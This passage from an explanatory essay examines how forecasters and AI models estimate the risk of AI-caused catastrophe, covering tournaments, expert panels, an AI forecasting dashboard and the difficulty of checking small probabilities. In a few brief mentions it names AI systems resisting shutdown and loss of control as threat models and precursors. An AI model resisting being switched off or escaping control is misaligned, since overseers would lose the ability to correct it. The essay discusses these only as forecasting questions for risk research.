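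The format may explain some of this. In comments on the announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single first forecast and often waiting more than a week for a response, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another had wanted video calls instead of comment threads. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left the superforecasters with far fewer experts to persuade or be persuaded by.

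The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from differing views of how dangerous the world is in general. An organiser can check for this by asking each panel member about one or two unrelated catastrophes, and the report should tell readers if members with high AI estimates also gave high estimates for those.

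The institute also surveyed the public. People who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would change estimates by a factor of a thousand, so an organiser should ask for each estimate in both formats and query any answers that don't match.

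### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to four results that AI systems went on to achieve, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
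|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' to 1 in 500. They weren't, because faster progress in language models raised all the scores at once, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four. A panel that answers ten questions about AI progress can likewise get all ten wrong for the same reason, so its record will look either very good or very bad.

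Averaging the two groups' forecasts doesn't help much. For the Olympiad, the average is 5.5%, which is better than the superforecasters' figure and worse than the experts', but still implies the result was very unlikely.

The experts' advantage on AI doesn't show that they were better forecasters. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own field, which helped the experts' forecasts on AI.

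Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Pooling helped, as it had on political questions: the participants' median was more accurate than an individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

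The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters weren't consistently more worried or less worried than the others.

That may mean the two skills are unrelated, but 38 questions are also a weak test. Many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, on which nearly everyone scores well, and one big surprise affected the AI questions. An organiser can't cite the tournament to justify giving more weight to members with good short-term scores, and a developer can't use superforecasters' lower estimates as a reason to dismiss the expert at 40%.

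### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute held a smaller, more intensive debate. It recruited 11 people who considered an AI catastrophe by 2100 very unlikely, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about one. The worried experts came through referrals from the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the effective altruism community. The 0.1% and 25% figures that Lohn expressed as triplets come from this study.

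Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for the reasons they disagreed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

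Some of the small movement was due to outside events rather than argument. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, and three of those said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried experts started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones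 to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents.

The groups were much closer on a broader question, the chance that within a thousand years AI will cause human extinction, halve the population, or leave people with very low well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried experts' was 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, and about whether a disaster would meet the original question's threshold of extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. One commenter on the study thought extremely bad outcomes from AI were perhaps five times as likely as extinction.

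Several sceptics also considered their own estimates alarmingly high. One thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. If two panel members differ by a factor of 25 but would recommend the same safeguards, their disagreement matters less to the developer than it seems. Anyone who writes a signed appendix should therefore also state what they think the developer should do.

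The participants looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. The best shared question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that an AI system could operate on its own and resist attempts to shut it down. The answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so most of the disagreement would remain in 2030.

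### The expert panel and its slow forecasts

Since these studies, the Forecasting Research Institute has set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers new questions every few months. In the ninth round, in May and June 2026, members estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They also estimated this chance for two scenarios, one where AI progress by 2030 is slow and AI is a capable assistant, and one where progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the scenario estimates, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the overall ones.

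| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Overall | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

*Median expert.*

The survey of 272 experts produced much higher figures for 2030, partly because it reported means and used a broader definition of catastrophe.

Readers can use the table to see how a mistake about AI progress would affect the risk estimate. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the overall figures for 2030 and 2050 would imply about a 25% chance of rapid progress. Raising that chance to 75% would increase the risk by 2030 from 0.3% to 0.8%, and the risk by 2050 from 2% to 4%. This calculation is rough because the panel's medians don't have to combine like one person's probabilities.

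Such a mistake is quite possible. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* makes a similar complaint about the best human and AI forecasters, citing a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year.

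Astral Codex Ten describes two views among forecasting researchers. Some think forecasters' errors about AI amount to a single piece of bad luck, because all AI capabilities rise together, and expect forecasters to do better in future. Others suspect good forecasters' usual method, which is to start from how often something has happened and adjust a little. That method works badly if a technology is improving faster than anything in the record.

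Either way, a larger panel wouldn't have solved the problem. The earlier formula for the error of an average assumed that experts' errors average zero. If they all share a bias of b, the expected squared error becomes

b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

The squared bias, b², doesn't shrink as the panel grows, so a panel whose forecasts are five years too late on average will still be five years too late with a thousand members.

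### A capability that arrived early

The institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, shows how this can happen in a risk assessment. The institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, who estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

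The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that both specialists and generalist forecasters had underestimated AI. Most participants expected models to match virologists in tests only after 2030, but a model had already done so by April 2025.

A government that had read only the 0.3% would have been relying on an estimate for conditions that no longer held. Someone who gave the capability a 10% chance of arriving in time would have calculated 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 1.5% = 0.42%, which would also have been too low. The study was still useful because it had printed the conditional estimate of 1.5%, so readers could see at once how much the specialists thought the new capability would raise the risk.

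But they shouldn't simply replace 0.3% with 1.5%. The organiser has to ask the specialist again, because when she learns that a model passed the test five years early, she may conclude that the world is more dangerous, or that the test was easier than she thought and a good score means less.

### A dashboard of forecasts by AI models

On 11 September 2026, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a public dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes the method, which it repeats every week:

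1. Take the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.
2. Let each model search the web and read sources on its own.
3. Collect its probabilities, a short explanation and its main sources.
4. Publish each model's forecast and the unweighted median.

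The launch figures for a catastrophe on the same scale as the expert panel's were:

| Catastrophe caused by AI | Models' median | Expert panel's median |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Taken at face value, the models' forecasts in the first two rows imply that the yearly risk will rise more than tenfold after the first year. A risk report that covers only the next 12 months could print 0.01% even if the forecast risk soon after is far higher, so it should also give an estimate for a longer period.

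The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the two middle forecasts add up to 12% and the mean of all four is 5.25%. Three of the four forecasts must have been at least 4.5%.

This clustering is less reassuring than it would be if the models were independent. Two of them come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all four have learned from much of the same text. Even if the correlation between their errors is only 0.5, the four together provide only as much information as 1.6 independent forecasters. The models can also find the expert panel's published estimates when they search the web, so their rough agreement with the panel about 2030 may not be separate evidence.

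The case for trusting the models rests on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute notes that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them, which becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

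Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in that comparison worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It also cites an earlier finding that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked this on ForecastBench's questions from prediction platforms. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the market price they had been given, and none, including the superforecasters' median, clearly beat it.

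A model that forecasts well by staying close to a good market price may forecast badly where no such price exists. For a catastrophe in 2050, the nearest substitute for a price is other people's published opinions.

The systems at the top of ForecastBench also aren't the four on the dashboard. The leader, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models and has its own procedure for finding news. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models are about six months behind such specialised systems. It also reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The dashboard publishes conditional forecasts too. The estimated risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%, if AI improved faster over the next six months than in each model's forecast.

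The dashboard is most useful for tracking changes, because it can put the same question to four models every week, which would be impractical with a panel of 46 biologists. If the models' median doubles in a month, an organiser can read their explanations and decide whether to ask the human panel again. She should first check that the institute hasn't replaced one of the models, because a new model could change the median even if nothing had happened in the world.

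### Why small probabilities are hard to check

The economist and columnist Tim Harford describes Tetlock's approach to vague predictions as making them precise, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that this is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of everyone. Humanity's survival to 2100 would also be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3%, because it is only about 1.03 times as likely under the lower forecast (0.9962 ÷ 0.97).

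For smaller disasters, an organiser could try to collect many questions. Suppose one panel gives each of 300 independent events a 0.1% chance, and another gives each a 1% chance. The table shows how many events to expect if one panel or the other is right.

| Events that happen | Chance if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 5% |
| One | 22% | 15% |
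| Two | 3% | 22% |
| Three or more | 0.4% | 58% |

Even if the true rate is 1%, there is a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of no events in 300 independent trials, which would make the panel that said 0.1% look right. Exactly one event wouldn't settle the matter either. It is slightly more likely at a rate of 0.1% than at 1%, even though it would seem to count against the 0.1% panel.

If none of the events in 300 independent questions happened, that result would favour an estimate of 0.1% over one of 1% by a factor of 15. But nobody has 300 independent questions about AI disasters, because the disasters would share a few causes, such as a dangerous flaw in one widely used model. If the 300 questions were only as informative as 30 independent ones, the chance of seeing no events would be 74% at a true rate of 1% and 97% at 0.1%. Seeing none would then favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.3.

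Waiting to see which figure is right would work no better. If no human-caused epidemic occurred and the risk stayed constant, it would take about 250 years for the evidence to favour the biological study's figure of 0.3% a year over its figure of 1.5% a year by 20 to 1.

As with seed questions, a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't show whether her forecast of 0.1% should be 1%. A risk report that prints her record should also give the lowest probability at which she has enough resolved forecasts to test her calibration.

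### Precursors, conditional questions and shorter horizons

Researchers can't score the forecasts that matter most, so they look for proxies. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a 2022 research proposal by Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Tetlock, calls for new kinds of forecasting tournaments that still hold forecasters accountable for short-term accuracy.

One proxy is a smaller disaster of the same kind. Harford likes the dashboard's forecasts of smaller losses because people can observe such losses, which may tell us something about larger risks. The expert panel has also forecast smaller disasters. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

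What the frequency of small disasters implies about huge ones depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people, 16 million times as many as one that killed 50. If the chance of exceeding a death toll is inversely proportional to the square root of the toll, one in 4,000 of the disasters that kill at least 50 people would be that large. If it is inversely proportional to the toll itself, only one in 16 million would be. An organiser can't learn which rule holds for the largest disasters by counting small accidents.

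The expert panel seems to believe neither. Its 2% for a catastrophe by 2050 is about a thirtieth of its 62% for the smaller event. The experts presumably expect a catastrophe to arise differently from an ordinary accident, for example through a deliberate attack or a loss of control. In that case, a decade without accidents would be little evidence about the larger risk. Near misses related to those causes, such as a model resisting being switched off, would be more informative.

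One way to choose those precursors is to ask conditional questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how much their estimate of the risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

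The researchers compared each question's value with the value of learning for certain whether AI would cause extinction. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 followed by an ineffectual response, had 6.3% of that value. The best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites had 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The superforecasters learned most from questions about actual harm, while the experts also valued questions about whether developers could make AI pursue the goals they intended.

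The exact figures don't mean much, because they come from only eight people making quick judgements about unlikely events. But an organiser could do a small version of this in an afternoon by asking each panel member to name one event in the next year that would double her estimate and one that would halve it.

If the aim is to bring two sides together, the event should also be one whose probability they dispute. Suppose a worried expert and a sceptic answer like this:

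| | Worried expert | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the precursor | 60% | 10% |
| Risk if it happens | 35% | 5.5% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 10% | 0.5% |

The gap between them is 24 points. The worried expert expects it to shrink to 21.5 on average (0.6 × 29.5 + 0.4 × 9.5), because she thinks the precursor will probably happen and alarm the sceptic. The sceptic expects an average gap of 11.5, because he thinks the precursor probably won't happen and she will become less worried. If they agreed on the chance of the precursor, the expected gap would stay at 24 points, since each person's two conditional estimates average to their current one.

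Short-term forecasts can be checked sooner, but the tournament found no link between forecasters' accuracy over three years and their views about 2100. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030 and will show whether accuracy over eight years is more informative.

The institute has also tried scoring people on how well they predict other participants' forecasts, which can be done without waiting for outcomes. In the tournament, those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. But this score rewards knowing what colleagues think, even when they are wrong. A participant who had predicted the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Mathematical Olympiad exactly would have earned a perfect score on that question, even though AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

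For a risk report, conditional questions with a deadline before the next edition are probably the best of these options. They test whether the panel understands how AI is developing and whether its members revise their estimates as they said they would. If an expert writes in November that a certain test result would raise her estimate from 1% to 5%, and the result arrives in March, the organiser can ask her for a new estimate and print it next to the 5% she predicted.
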